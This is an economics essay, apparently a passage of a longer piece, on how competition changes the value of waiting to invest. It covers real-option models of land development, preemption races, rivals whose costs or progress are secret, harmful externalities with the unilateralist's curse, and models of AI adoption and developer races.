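Building six units today brings a profit of $120,000, and building nine brings $90,000. An owner who waits will build nine units if the price rises, for a profit of $270,000, or six if it falls, for $60,000. Titman values these outcomes without assuming anything about the odds or the owner's attitude to risk. The price of a unit today, its rent and the interest rate imply that a dollar payable only if prices rise is worth about 42 cents now, and a dollar payable only if they fall is worth about 48 cents. The empty lot is therefore worth $141,071,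 which is $21,071 more than the profit from building at once.

About $8,600 of that difference arises because the owner saves more interest on the construction cost than she loses in rent. The other $12,500 comes from being able to choose the larger building if prices rise. Titman concludes that a height limit can speed up construction, because it removes the reason to wait to see which size is best. For example, if the rent were $10,000, an owner who could build nine units would wait, but one limited to six would start immediately.

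Titman then considers many identical lots whose owners compete for the same tenants. If everyone waited, there would be no condominiums to rent this year, so rents would rise until some owners were willing to build. With the original numbers, and next year's prices unchanged, the rent would rise to about $11,900 and the price of a unit to about $103,500. Owners would then be indifferent between building now and waiting, since each would be worth $141,071. Each lot keeps its value despite the competition because the supply of lots is fixed.

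### When sites run out

To see how much of the premium comes from scarce land, suppose each plant in the running example needs a site, and many small owners hold a fixed number of identical sites. The owners still build whenever the price reaches 8, because Leahy's argument about later entry also applies.

Every unused site must be worth the same, including the last one anyone will build on. Because no one can enter after that, the owner of the last site is in the lone firm's position and will gain 100 on the day of building. Suppose half the sites are in use and the price is 8. Demand has to grow by 59% before the last site is built on, and a dollar paid then is worth about 40 cents today. Each unused site is therefore worth 40, and the option premium is 40%. The premium was 5% when a tenth of the sites were in use, and it will be 100% for the last one.

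An investor who has to buy a site doesn't gain this premium, which goes to whoever owned the site before it became scarce. She pays 40 for the site and 100 for the plant, and together they are worth 140.

A planner with the same number of sites would also build at 8, so scarcity does not make anyone wait too long. Scarcity gives landowners part of the value that consumers would otherwise receive. This premium differs from the one in Grenadier's model, which firms earn by holding back capacity.

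### Giving up one business to build another

*An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Novy-Marx, 2007) studies an industry with infinitely many firms, each too small to affect the price, in which a firm must give up an existing business to expand. The 2003 draft gives the example of a Manhattan landlord who must demolish a tenement, and lose its rents, before putting up an office tower.

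The cost of a new building rises more than in proportion to its size. If costs are quadratic, a building twice as large costs four times as much. Firms can rebuild as often as they like, and they start with different sizes.

The firms could not all have the same size and follow the same plan, because at least one would want to leave it. Suppose they did, and every firm doubled its capacity when the price reached 8. With the running example's demand, the price would drop to about 5 and take time to recover. One firm could instead keep its old building until the price returned to 8, which would save interest on the construction cost but lose some rent. If the interest saved exceeds the rent lost, the firm should wait. If it is less, the firm should have rebuilt when the price first passed 5 on its way up, because it faced the same trade-off then. If the two are equal, the firm does better to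 rebuild partway through the recovery.

Firms therefore take turns. The owner of an empty lot considering a thirty-storey tower does not compete with the owner of the fifteen-storey apartment block next door, who would give up too much rent by rebuilding. The apartment owner may compete later, when the city has room for a sixty-storey tower. Novy-Marx makes the same argument about Boeing, which had more to lose than Airbus from introducing a new jumbo jet because it had a large business selling 747s.

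Comparing two cities shows how the turns are spaced. Suppose rents are twice as high in Manhattan as in Houston, and construction costs rise with the square of the number of storeys. A twenty-storey tower in Manhattan then earns as much as four ten-storey towers in Houston, and expanding it to forty storeys costs as much as expanding all four Houston towers to twenty. The owner of the Manhattan tower faces the same choice as an owner of the four Houston towers, so a building twice as large is due for replacement when rents are twice as high.

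In the running example with quadratic costs, each firm rebuilds to about 2.9 times its current size, and rebuilds again when the price reaches 2.9 times its level at the last rebuild. The smallest firm always rebuilds next and becomes the largest. The industry as a whole grows in tiny steps, even though each firm expands in big jumps.

### Why the premium stays positive

A firm in this industry waits until the extra income from rebuilding, projected forward at today's price, is worth β/(β − 1) times the construction cost. In the running example this multiple is two, as it is for the lone firm and for the firms in Leahy's industry. The three cases differ in how the price can move afterwards.

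In Leahy's industry the price is at a ceiling when a firm builds. In Novy-Marx's it can still rise, because the next firm has a larger business to give up and a more expensive building to put up. Let d be the percentage by which the price rises when demand goes 1% above its previous record. Novy-Marx shows that an income of p a year is then worth

(p/(r − μ)) · (β − 1)/(β − d)

when the price is at a record. With d equal to zero, this is the value of a plant at the competitive ceiling. The firm builds when p/(r − μ) is β/(β − 1) times the construction cost, so the extra income is worth β/(β − d) times that cost, and the option premium is

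d/(β − d).

For the running example this gives:

| Cost of a building twice as large | Price rise when demand goes 1% above its record | Option premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the limit of constant costs) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 times | 0.43% | 27% |
| 4 times | 0.60% | 43% |
| 8 times | 0.75% | 60% |
| Rivals never build | 1% | 100% |

Novy-Marx attributes the surviving premium to opportunity costs and to differences between firms. These factors explain the order in which firms build, but they do not seem enough to create a premium. As construction costs approach constant returns, the premium goes to zero, even though the firms still differ in size and have to abandon their old businesses. Titman's lots keep their value even though they are identical.

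Both models need a limited number of places to build. Novy-Marx's model needs this limit even though it has infinitely many firms. If doubling a building's size quadruples its cost, very small buildings cost almost nothing per unit of capacity, so outsiders who could create new sites would put up vast numbers of them and the price would collapse. In Leahy's industry anyone can add a small plant at constant cost, and in Grenadier's each of the n firms can, so a firm that waits in either industry has no opportunity reserved for it.

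### The comparison with a single firm

The abstract of Novy-Marx's published paper describes option premia as "unmitigated" relative to the standard single-firm model "when both are calibrated to observables". The claim depends largely on that calibration, so it doesn't imply that firms lose nothing to competition.

Suppose demand grows by 3% a year with a volatility of 20%, the discount rate is 6%, and construction costs are quadratic. Then β is 1.5, and a lone firm with one small unit to build would have a premium of 200%. In the competitive industry, d is 0.6, which lowers the premium to 67%. Rivals' building absorbs part of each rise in demand, so the long-run volatility of the price is only 12%. An analyst who put the price's actual growth and volatility into the single-firm formula would also get 67%.

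The two figures agree because the analyst is measuring a price that competition has already made less volatile. Someone valuing a company from market data can therefore get the right premium from a formula that ignores competitors, even though rivals have removed two-thirds of the premium the firm would have had without them.

The remaining option value can still make up most of a firm's value. In this example, just before a firm rebuilds, its right to expand is worth twice as much as its existing business.

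However, the analyst would get the timing slightly wrong and expect firms to rebuild at a price about 13% lower than they do. New building limits firms' gains but not their losses, which gives them another reason to wait that the single-firm formula omits. Novy-Marx's claim that competitive firms may delay longer than the standard model predicts is also about this comparison.

### The producers that expand most easily

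In the model that Kardaras and colleagues published in December 2025, producers can expand without abandoning anything. Each one invests in what the paper calls capability, which lowers its production costs, and adjusts its output as the price changes. New firms cannot enter.

Because returns diminish, a producer's earlier units of capability are worth more to it than its later ones. It invests until the last unit is only just worth adding, and keeps the profit on the earlier ones. Rivals cannot take this profit by expanding first, because their investment improves only their own operations, but they can reduce it by lowering the price.

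In the long run, how much competitors reduce the option's value depends on the producers whose returns diminish most slowly. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 1.5, β is 2, production costs are quadratic in output, and doubling capability raises every producer's profit by 41% at a given price. The paper's formulas then imply that the last unit a producer adds is worth 38% more than it cost, if the producer never expands again. If doubling capability instead raised profit by 74% for a small group of producers, that group would eventually account for most of the industry's growth, and the 38% premium would fall towards 14% for every producer. An owner's special position is therefore worth less if even a few rivals can expand at nearly constant returns.

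### What rivals cannot copy

Land prices give some evidence that owners keep part of the option's value. *House price uncertainty, timing of development, and vacant land prices* (Cunningham, 2006) found that in the Seattle area a one-standard-deviation rise in price uncertainty made development 11% less likely and raised the price of vacant land by 1.6%. Risk-averse investors would also build less when prices were uncertain, but they would probably pay less for land. The price effect is small, though, and does not measure the whole premium.

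Owners may keep a lot empty even when they are certain that demand will keep growing, because a building that suits the city today may soon be too small. Lange and Teulings (2023), in *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, study why land stays vacant while housing demand is booming.

In any industry, whether the option keeps its value depends on whether a firm that waits still owns something its rivals cannot copy. A landowner can still build on her own lot after someone else puts up a tower on the next block. The firms in Steg's duopoly have no such protection, because each can "expropriate the growth options" of the other by building the next plants itself.

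A unique asset preserves the value of waiting only if rivals cannot serve the same customers without it. A plot on the edge of a city surrounded by cheap farmland is as hard to copy as one in Westwood, but its owner can expect almost no premium, because new building on the farmland will hold rents down. The advantage also has to last as long as the wait. A mineral deposit stays in the ground, but a technical lead, such as one in artificial intelligence, keeps its value only if competitors cannot catch up while the firm waits.

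## What if the first to move takes the whole prize?

Some markets have room for only one investor. Wal-Mart built its early business by opening discount stores in American towns too small to support two. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) use this example in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* to motivate a model in which the first firm to invest gets everything. Tan treats the race for advanced AI as a contest of this kind.

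Suppose the running example has room for a single plant, and whoever builds it keeps all its income. Nobody can enter later, so the price has no ceiling and the plant is worth 25 times the current price. A lone firm would invest at a price of 8, when the plant is worth 200. But two identical firms that know everything about each other will each try to invest just before the other. This pushes investment earlier, down to the break-even price of 4, when the plant is worth its cost of 100. Adding a third firm doesn't lower the investment price further, because two firms already compete away the whole premium.

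When two firms could react to each other by building many small plants, they stopped undercutting each other at 8, because later plants would hold down the price. The winner of a single prize faces no later entrants, so it breaks even at 4. Lambrecht and Perraudin explain in the same way why their trigger falls to the break-even level as the number of firms grows, while Leahy's trigger stays at the lone firm's level.

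The race also destroys the social gain from waiting, which is 25 at a price of 4 if the plant's income equals its full value to society. In a competitive industry, consumers receive the value that firms give up, but in this race nobody receives it.

When firms have different costs, the cheaper one keeps some of the premium. Suppose one firm can build for 80 and the other for 100. The cheaper firm can safely wait until the price is just below 4, the price at which its rival would break even, and it then gains almost 20. If its cost were below 50, its own best trigger would be below 4 and it could ignore its rival. A third firm matters only if it can build for less than 100.

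### When rivals' costs are secret

Firms that stand to lose everything in a race have a strong reason to agree to share the prize. Lambrecht and Perraudin doubt that a model with complete information can explain why they don't. In their model, each firm knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of its rivals' costs. A firm with a higher cost waits for a higher price before investing, so no firm knows exactly when a rival will invest.

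Let h measure the threat from one rival. If the price rises 1% above its previous record and the rival has not yet invested, there is a chance of about h% that it does so now. A firm with cost I and n such rivals should invest at a price of

(r − μ)I · (β + nh)/(β + nh − 1).

This is the lone firm's formula with nh added to β. In general h varies with the price, but Lambrecht and Perraudin find a distribution of costs for which h is constant. Under that distribution, a higher h means that rivals' costs are closer together. Among rivals whose costs exceed 100, half have costs above 200 when h = 1, and half have costs above 107 when h = 10.

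The table applies the formula to a firm with a cost of 100. It also shows how much of the project's value remains when firms race to invest, compared with an agreement to let the lowest-cost firm invest at its own best time.

| Number of firms | Trigger, h = 1 | Value that survives, h = 1 | Trigger, h = 10 | Value that survives, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 89% | 4.36 | 31% |
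| 3 | 5.33 | 75% | 4.19 | 17% |
| 5 | 4.80 | 56% | 4.10 | 9% |
| 10 | 4.40 | 33% | 4.04 | 4% |

When costs differ widely, one rival removes half of the firm's option premium but only 11% of the project's value, because investing somewhat too early loses little value. Further rivals reduce the value more, since each pushes the trigger further from the best one. When costs are nearly the same, the first rival causes most of the loss, much as it does with full information.

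Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, solve the model for any number of investors and a much wider range of cost distributions. If every cost between some minimum and a maximum C_U is equally likely, an investor with cost C and N − 1 rivals should invest when the project's value reaches approximately

C + (C_U − C)/N.

The exact trigger is slightly lower. Under the formula, if costs range from 50 to 80, an investor whose cost is 50 waits for a value of about 65 against one rival, 60 against two, 56 against four and 53 against nine. The same formula describes bidding in an auction where the lowest price wins the contract. It equals the average cost of the investor's cheapest rival, given that all the rivals have higher costs than the investor. With full information, the cheapest firm waits until its closest rival would break even, but when costs are secret it has to estimate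 that point.

Anderson and colleagues also tested the model on 72 students. Each student watched the value of a project move across a screen and pressed a key to invest, sometimes alone and sometimes against two others whose costs were hidden. The median student invested at a value of 80 or 87 when alone, depending on how fast the value tended to grow and how likely the project was to expire. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67, and changing those conditions made no clear difference. The investor with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time.

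These results support the prediction that rivals make investors move sooner, but the experiment compared only lone investors and groups of three, so it does not show how the effect grows with each additional rival. Students in groups accepted smaller margins as the session went on. Students who played alone mostly invested earlier than the theory recommends, which made the difference between the two settings smaller than predicted.

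A firm may not know whether it has a rival. *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (De Angelis and Ekström, 2019) studies two investors who each think the other may not exist. If a firm in the running example thinks there is an even chance of an identical rival, and any rival thinks the same, its option at a price of 4 is worth 12.5, half its value to a lone firm. *The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the option in such games keeps a share of its value equal to the chance that there is no rival.

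In this example, no firm invests until the price reaches about 4.7. Above that price, each firm picks the moment to invest at random, so that a rival can't plan to invest just before it. Each time the price sets a new record and nobody invests, it becomes less likely that a rival exists. If the price reaches 8 and nobody has invested, a firm can be sure it has no rival.

### When rivals' progress is secret

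A firm developing a new product may know its rivals' costs but not how well their work is going. *Competitive Real Options Under Private Information* (Gorno and Iachan, 2019) gives the example of several companies developing a self-driving car. One company's prototype may reveal a fault, or its supplier may drop out, without the other companies finding out.

In their model, X is what a firm would expect to earn by launching its product today, before paying a launch cost K. Each firm sees only its own X, which changes according to

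dX = μ dt + σ dz.

This X differs from the price in the running example in three ways. Each firm has its own X, which moves independently of the others. The drift μ and volatility σ are amounts per year rather than percentages, and μ is positive because products improve on average as firms work on them. The first firm to launch receives X − K, and the others get nothing.

Suppose a firm that has not yet been beaten faces a chance λ dt of being beaten in the next short interval dt. The value V of its option then satisfies

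(r + λ)V = μV′ + ½σ²V″.

As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the threat of defeat works like an addition of λ to the discount rate. The solution has the form A·e^(ξX), and requiring equal values and equal slopes at the trigger, as for the lone firm, gives

X* = K + 1/ξ, where ξ = (√(μ² + 2σ²(r + λ)) − μ)/σ².

The firm launches once the product is worth 1/ξ more than it costs. McDonald and Siegel take the threat as given, but Gorno and Iachan derive it from the rivals' choices.

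To see what determines λ, consider what a firm learns from the fact that nobody has launched. A rival with a nearly finished product would probably have launched by now, so the silence suggests that its work has gone badly. Meanwhile, every rival's product tends to improve with time. In the long run these two effects balance, and each rival's chance of launching settles at ½(μ/σ)² a year. With N identical firms, each has N − 1 rivals, so

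λ = (N − 1) · ½(μ/σ)².

The rivals' trigger does not appear in this formula. If rivals become willing to launch weaker products, those close to finishing launch sooner, and those that remain are likely to be further behind. In the long run, the threat from each rival is the same as before.

Take μ = 0.1, σ = 0.2, r = 4% and a launch cost of 1. Each rival then adds 0.125 to λ.

| Number of firms | Long-run threat of defeat λ, per year | Required margin over cost |
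|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 0.18 |

Because the launch costs 1, the last column is also the option premium. The first rival cuts it from 269% to 76%, and further rivals reduce it slowly. With many firms, the premium is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many firms. It drops below 10% only when there are 25 firms. In Grenadier's shared market, the premium falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

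Only a small part of the lone firm's margin comes from uncertainty. Even if its product improved by exactly 0.1 every year, the firm would wait until its profit reached 2.5, when a year's interest on the profit would equal a year's improvement. Uncertainty raises that threshold by 0.19. In this example, the first rival therefore mostly destroys the gain from finishing the product, rather than the gain from learning how good it is.

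Secrecy protects the premium only if progress is unpredictable. As σ falls, each firm can work out where its rivals must be, and the margin shrinks towards zero even with just two firms, as it did with full information.

The number of firms can also be a poor measure of competition, because the threat from each rival depends on its own μ/σ. In the long run, one rival with a ratio of 0.5 is as threatening as 25 rivals with a ratio of 0.1 each. In Gorno and Iachan's main simulation, progress is so erratic that the ratio is only 0.04. A lone firm would require a margin of 5.9 times the launch cost, and adding a second firm lowers this only to 5.75 in the long run.

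The same simulation shows that long-run results can be a poor guide to the early years. Both firms start from a position that everyone knows, and either could have a lucky breakthrough early on. The threat of defeat rises to almost 2.5% a year, which more than doubles the effective discount rate from 2%, and the required margin drops to about 3.8. If nobody launches, each firm concludes that the other has had setbacks, and the required margin rises again over several decades. Adding a third firm more than doubles the early threat, because firms that expect more competition also launch sooner.

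A known lead makes the early race more intense. If one firm starts halfway to breaking even, the firm behind becomes willing to launch a weaker product, since it is more likely to be beaten soon. The leader responds by lowering its standard, though by less.

Gorno and Iachan note that these results depend on the possibility of bad news. In a race where firms can only move forward, a long silence would suggest that a rival is close to finishing, and competition would steadily intensify. They also leave out setbacks that hit every firm at once, such as a change in regulation, from which each firm would learn something about the others.

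### Several prizes taken in turn

Moving second is often worth something. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes a model by the economist Helen Weeds in which two firms compete for a patent. The first to succeed wins it, but that may not be the firm that started research first. One firm starts early and the other waits for the patent to become more valuable, so both keep some of the option's value. The leader still starts sooner than a planner running both laboratories would want.

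In *Investment in oligopoly under uncertainty*, Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2009) study a new market that several identical firms can enter, each with one large plant. Each entry reduces the income of the firms already there. Adding a third potential entrant can then delay the first investment.

In the running example, suppose a plant earns the full price p while it is alone in the market. Each plant earns 40% of p when there are two, 20% when there are three, 12% when there are four and 8% when there are five. With these numbers, the model gives the following results.

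| Number of firms | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at | Third firm enters at | Value of all the firms' options when p is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 5.71 | 13.3 | 40 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.41 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.56 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 0.8 |

The last firm to enter has nobody left to race, so it waits until its own income would reach 8, just as a lone firm does. With two firms, this happens at a price of 20. The firm that enters first has the market to itself until then. Both firms want to lead, so each plans to enter before the other, which pushes the first entry earlier until leading is worth no more than following. This happens at a price of 5.

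A third firm creates a race for second place. Whoever comes second now wants to enter well before the third, so the second entry happens earlier, at 13.3 instead of 20. This shortens the leader's time alone in the market and makes leading worth less. Firms therefore compete less fiercely to be first, and the first entry happens later, at 5.71 instead of 5. A fourth firm brings the third entry forward, which makes coming second less attractive, so the second entry happens later and the first earlier than with three firms.

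These changes in the first trigger become small after three or four firms. In an earlier version with the same title, Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006) calculate triggers for up to ten firms in a different example and find that the changes shrink in the same way. They observe that a policymaker who wants a market to start early should hope for an even number of competitors, although this hardly matters when there are many firms.

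As the number of firms increases from two to five, the trigger for the first investment rises from 5 to 5.56, while the combined value of the firms' options falls from 8 to 0.8. Every firm, including the leader, expects to earn only what the last entrant earns, and the more firms there are, the longer the last entrant has to wait for its share of the market to be worth having. The date of the first investment is therefore a poor guide to how much profit competition has destroyed.

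A third firm can also speed up the first investment. If two firms in the market each earned 80% of the price instead of 40%, being alone would be only slightly better than sharing with one other firm. With only two potential entrants, the firms would enter at prices of 6.67 and 10. If a third firm could also enter, which would cut each firm's income to 20% of the price, the firms would mainly want to avoid coming last. Two would then enter together at 5.71, and the third would wait until the price reached 40.

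These effects do not depend on uncertainty. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) finds the same weakening of the race to be first, and the same simultaneous entry, when demand is certain and firms wait only because the cost of investing falls over time. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) shows that having more than two competitors does not make the first entry into a Cournot market earlier, and that every later entry happens sooner than is best for society.

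## What if moving early harms everyone?

Competitive firms build at the efficient time only if the price reflects everything that people gain or lose from a new plant. When a new plant lowers the price, existing plants lose income, but customers gain the same amount, so this loss doesn't make the timing inefficient. Economists call it a pecuniary externality. If the new plant also poisons a river, the people downstream lose and nobody gains in return. Economists call this damage a technological externality, and only this kind makes the efficiency proof fail.

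### Adding the harm to the cost

Suppose each plant in the running example causes expected damage H to outsiders when someone builds it. Everyone knows H, it is the same for every plant, and waiting does not change it. The true cost of a plant is then I + H. The planner can still choose the best date for each plant separately, as before, and should now build when the price reaches

p*(1 + H/I).

The efficient trigger is 12 when the harm H is 50, and 24 when H is 200. A competitive firm builds at 8 in both cases because it pays only the plant's cost of 100. Di Corato and Maoz (2023), in *Externality control and endogenous market structure under uncertainty*, find the same gap in an industry like Leahy's. Their firms' trigger is proportional to private cost alone, while the planner's is proportional to the sum of private and external cost.

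Firms with market power also wait beyond 8, although for a different reason. The n Cournot firms in Grenadier's model build at p*·nγ/(nγ − 1). This equals the efficient trigger when

n = (1 + I/H)/γ.

At that number of firms, the option premium, 1/(nγ − 1), equals H/I, so the profit margin the firms wait for is as large as the damage they ignore. With γ = 1.5, that number is four if H is 20, two if H is 50, and one if H is 200. If H is above 200, even a monopolist builds too early.

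The table shows what society gains from new plants after subtracting the harm, again starting from one unit of capacity and a price of 4.

| Number of firms | Trigger | Society's gain, H = 50 | Society's gain, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 48.6 | −19.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 45.5 | −39.0 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 42.0 | −56.0 |
| Infinitely many | 8 | 37.5 | −75.0 |

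The number of firms makes only a modest difference when H is 50, and monopoly is exactly as bad as perfect competition. When H is 200, having three or more firms in the industry is worse than building no new plants.

A race for a single prize is even worse. Two identical firms compete away the whole gain from the plant, so society loses H.

### Why this is no case for monopoly

As Fullerton and Metcalf explain in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (2002), economists had followed Arthur Pigou in recommending a tax equal to the damage from one more unit of pollution. In 1969, the economist James Buchanan showed that this rule needs changing for a monopolist, because market power can offset pollution by holding down output. A monopolist produces too little for its customers, but producing more would add to its pollution. Unless a government knows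 whether the low output or the pollution does more harm, it cannot tell whether it should tax the monopolist at all.

In the running example, suppose H is 50 and the government charges a monopolist 50 for each plant. The monopolist was already waiting too long, and the tax raises its trigger from 24 to 36, which reduces society's gain from 37.5 to 27.8.

The same arithmetic doesn't justify letting a dangerous industry merge into one firm, because a monopolist waits to protect its own income and its trigger doesn't depend on the harm. The monopolist's trigger of 24 is efficient when H is 200, but if scientists discovered that H was 400, the efficient trigger would rise to 40 and the monopolist would still build at 24. It would also refuse to spend 10 on a safer design that cut H from 50 to 20, because other people would get the benefit.

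Charging firms H per plant solves both problems in a competitive industry. Because firms then face the full cost, they build at p*(1 + H/I) for any H and adopt any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. When H = 50, the charge yields the full 50, which would otherwise require exactly two Cournot firms that do not react to each other's investments.

A limit on the industry's size is a poorer substitute for the tax. Di Corato and Maoz find that, until the industry reaches the limit, firms enter at the same price as they would without it. After that, no firm can enter, however strong demand becomes. In an earlier paper, *Production externalities and investment caps*, they assume that harm is proportional to output and find that the best limit is either none or an immediate ban on new entry.

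In the running example, a plant built when the price is 8 costs 100 and provides output worth 200 to society, so free entry is better than a ban as long as H is less than 100. Greater volatility raises that threshold because it makes firms wait for a higher price, even though they ignore the harm. At a volatility of 30%, a ban is better only if H exceeds 176. If volatility is 20% and H is 150, free entry loses 37.5, a ban yields zero, and a tax of 150 yields a gain of 30.

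The advantage of the tax depends on the government's ability to adjust it. In Di Corato and Maoz's 2023 model, each further unit of output does more damage than the last, so the right tax rises as the industry grows. If the government had to fix the tax permanently at the outset, a limit on output could work better when damage rises steeply. Someone must also estimate H and collect the tax, which is hard when the damage is a rare disaster that could bankrupt the firm responsible.

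### When one move causes the whole loss

The harm discussed so far grows in proportion to the number of plants, so a slower expansion causes less of it. Some harms, though, come all at once from whoever acts first. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia. Many others there could have done the same, but once his rabbits had spread, it made little difference whether they did.

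The first firm to move determines when this kind of harm occurs for everyone. If four firms would wait for a price of 20 and a fifth would move at 9, the harm occurs when the price reaches 9, regardless of the average of the five trigger prices and even if the other four firms agree to wait.

The earliest mover need not be greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to act only if the result would be good for everyone, but who may misjudge whether it would be. If an action is in fact harmful and each of N people has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them acts is

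1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 5%, the probability is 23% with five people and 40% with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and by more when there are more people, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth.

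The formula assumes that the firms' errors are independent. If every firm relied on the same safety study, they would all be right or wrong together, and the probability would stay at 5% however many firms there were. Firms that read the same research and hire from the same universities probably make partly correlated errors.

The formula also assumes that every firm is equally likely to err. Suppose four of five firms each have a 5% chance of misjudging and the fifth has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one acts is then 43%, slightly higher than with ten firms that each have a 5% chance. Improving the judgement of one careless firm can therefore reduce the risk more than removing several careful ones.

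### More actors, more caution

People who understand the curse can correct for it. Each should ask what the action is likely to be worth if everyone else has decided against it, because her decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate each person should require before acting, assuming that the action's true value and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person deciding alone should act whenever her estimate is above 0. In a group of two, each person should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and in a group of four, at least 1.

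As the number of firms grows, a firm racing for a prize lowers its trigger, whereas a firm that cares about the common good should raise its own. The gap between the two triggers therefore widens.

A majority vote requires less information than the calculation, which depends on knowing how many others could act and how reliable their judgements are. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least three do is only about 0.1%. Requiring everyone to agree would protect even better against harmful actions, but it would let any one person block a good one. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial action, five people would block it 23% of the time.

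Scientists have sometimes managed to wait together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Such agreements are harder when some of those able to act refuse to take part or can't be identified.

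Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity, because dissidents acting alone have often produced progress. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. A reply published online, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession.

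Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped correct for it. Neither point establishes how often acting alone has done good. But most historical cases involve mistakes that societies could survive and learn from, so they are weak evidence about actions whose worst outcome is permanent.

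### Learning from those who go first

Firms move too early when the harm from doing so falls on others, but they may wait too long when they can learn by watching whoever goes first.

Rob (1991), in *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty*, studies a new market whose size nobody knows. Firms enter in waves, and each wave can see whether earlier entrants are making money. Rob finds that competitive entry is always slower than it should be.

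A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a market has room for between 0 and 100 plants, with every number equally likely. Each plant costs 5 to build and earns 1 a year until the market is full, then nothing. Income a year from now is worth 90% as much as income today. The formulas in Rob's 1988 working paper, *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty*, imply that firms build about 9 plants in the first year, while a planner would build 24.

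The difference comes entirely from the value of information. Building one more plant this year may show that the market is already full, which would save the cost of every plant that firms would otherwise build next year. The planner counts that saving, but the firm that builds the extra plant doesn't because the saving goes to others.

In Rob's model, entrants learn the result after one period. The faults of a new technology often emerge gradually, and sooner when more people use it. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study this case when adoption is irreversible. A planner has a reason to adopt early, because adoption produces information for later decisions, and a reason to wait, because the current decision would then be better informed. Individual adopters consider only the reason to wait, so they adopt too late.

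Part of Leahy's result still holds in this model. Like the myopic firm, an adopter that ignores all later adoption still chooses the best time for itself, but the planner would no longer choose that time.

A firm that delays to study a danger produces knowledge that other firms can use. Suppose each of five firms would save 30 by knowing whether a design is safe, and a study to find out would cost 50. The firms would save 150 in total, but none would pay for the study alone if the results became public. Competing firms can therefore do too little careful study before anyone moves, and can also wait too long for somebody else to go first.

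### Does time reveal the danger, or does use?

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposing conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers a technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that people find out. After ten years with no sign of danger, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%.

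If some industries could not abandon the technology after a disaster, a planner would introduce it gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is harmful to society can be very profitable. Taxes that differ between industries can correct both errors. If such taxes are impractical, prohibiting the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough can help.

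Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. In their model, a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, so faster improvement raises the potential harm. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this process "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In the paper's two-period model, the more widely people adopt a harmful technology in the first period, the more likely they are to notice the harm before the second.

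Suppose that in each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 but also causes damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best level of adoption in the first period is then as follows.

| How people discover harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best adoption in the first period |
|---|---|---|
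| By using the technology | Yes | 100% |
| By using the technology | No | 69% |
| By laboratory tests that detect half of harmful technologies | No | 0% |

If people can undo adoption, using the technology may be worthwhile even when they expect an immediate loss. With a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also shows whether the technology is safe, and the chance to keep using it if it is safe is worth 0.63.

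This argument for moving early works only if the first signs of harm arrive while people can still respond. An airline can ground a new aircraft after one engine fails, and every other airline learns from it. If the first failure does all the damage, early use reveals the danger too late for anyone to act, and society has to learn from tests or smaller failures instead.

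## What do models of AI races say about the number of developers?

Economists and philosophers have built several models of developers racing towards advanced AI. In most of those that compare one developer with two, the danger is greater with two, but their results differ on whether it is greater still with five.

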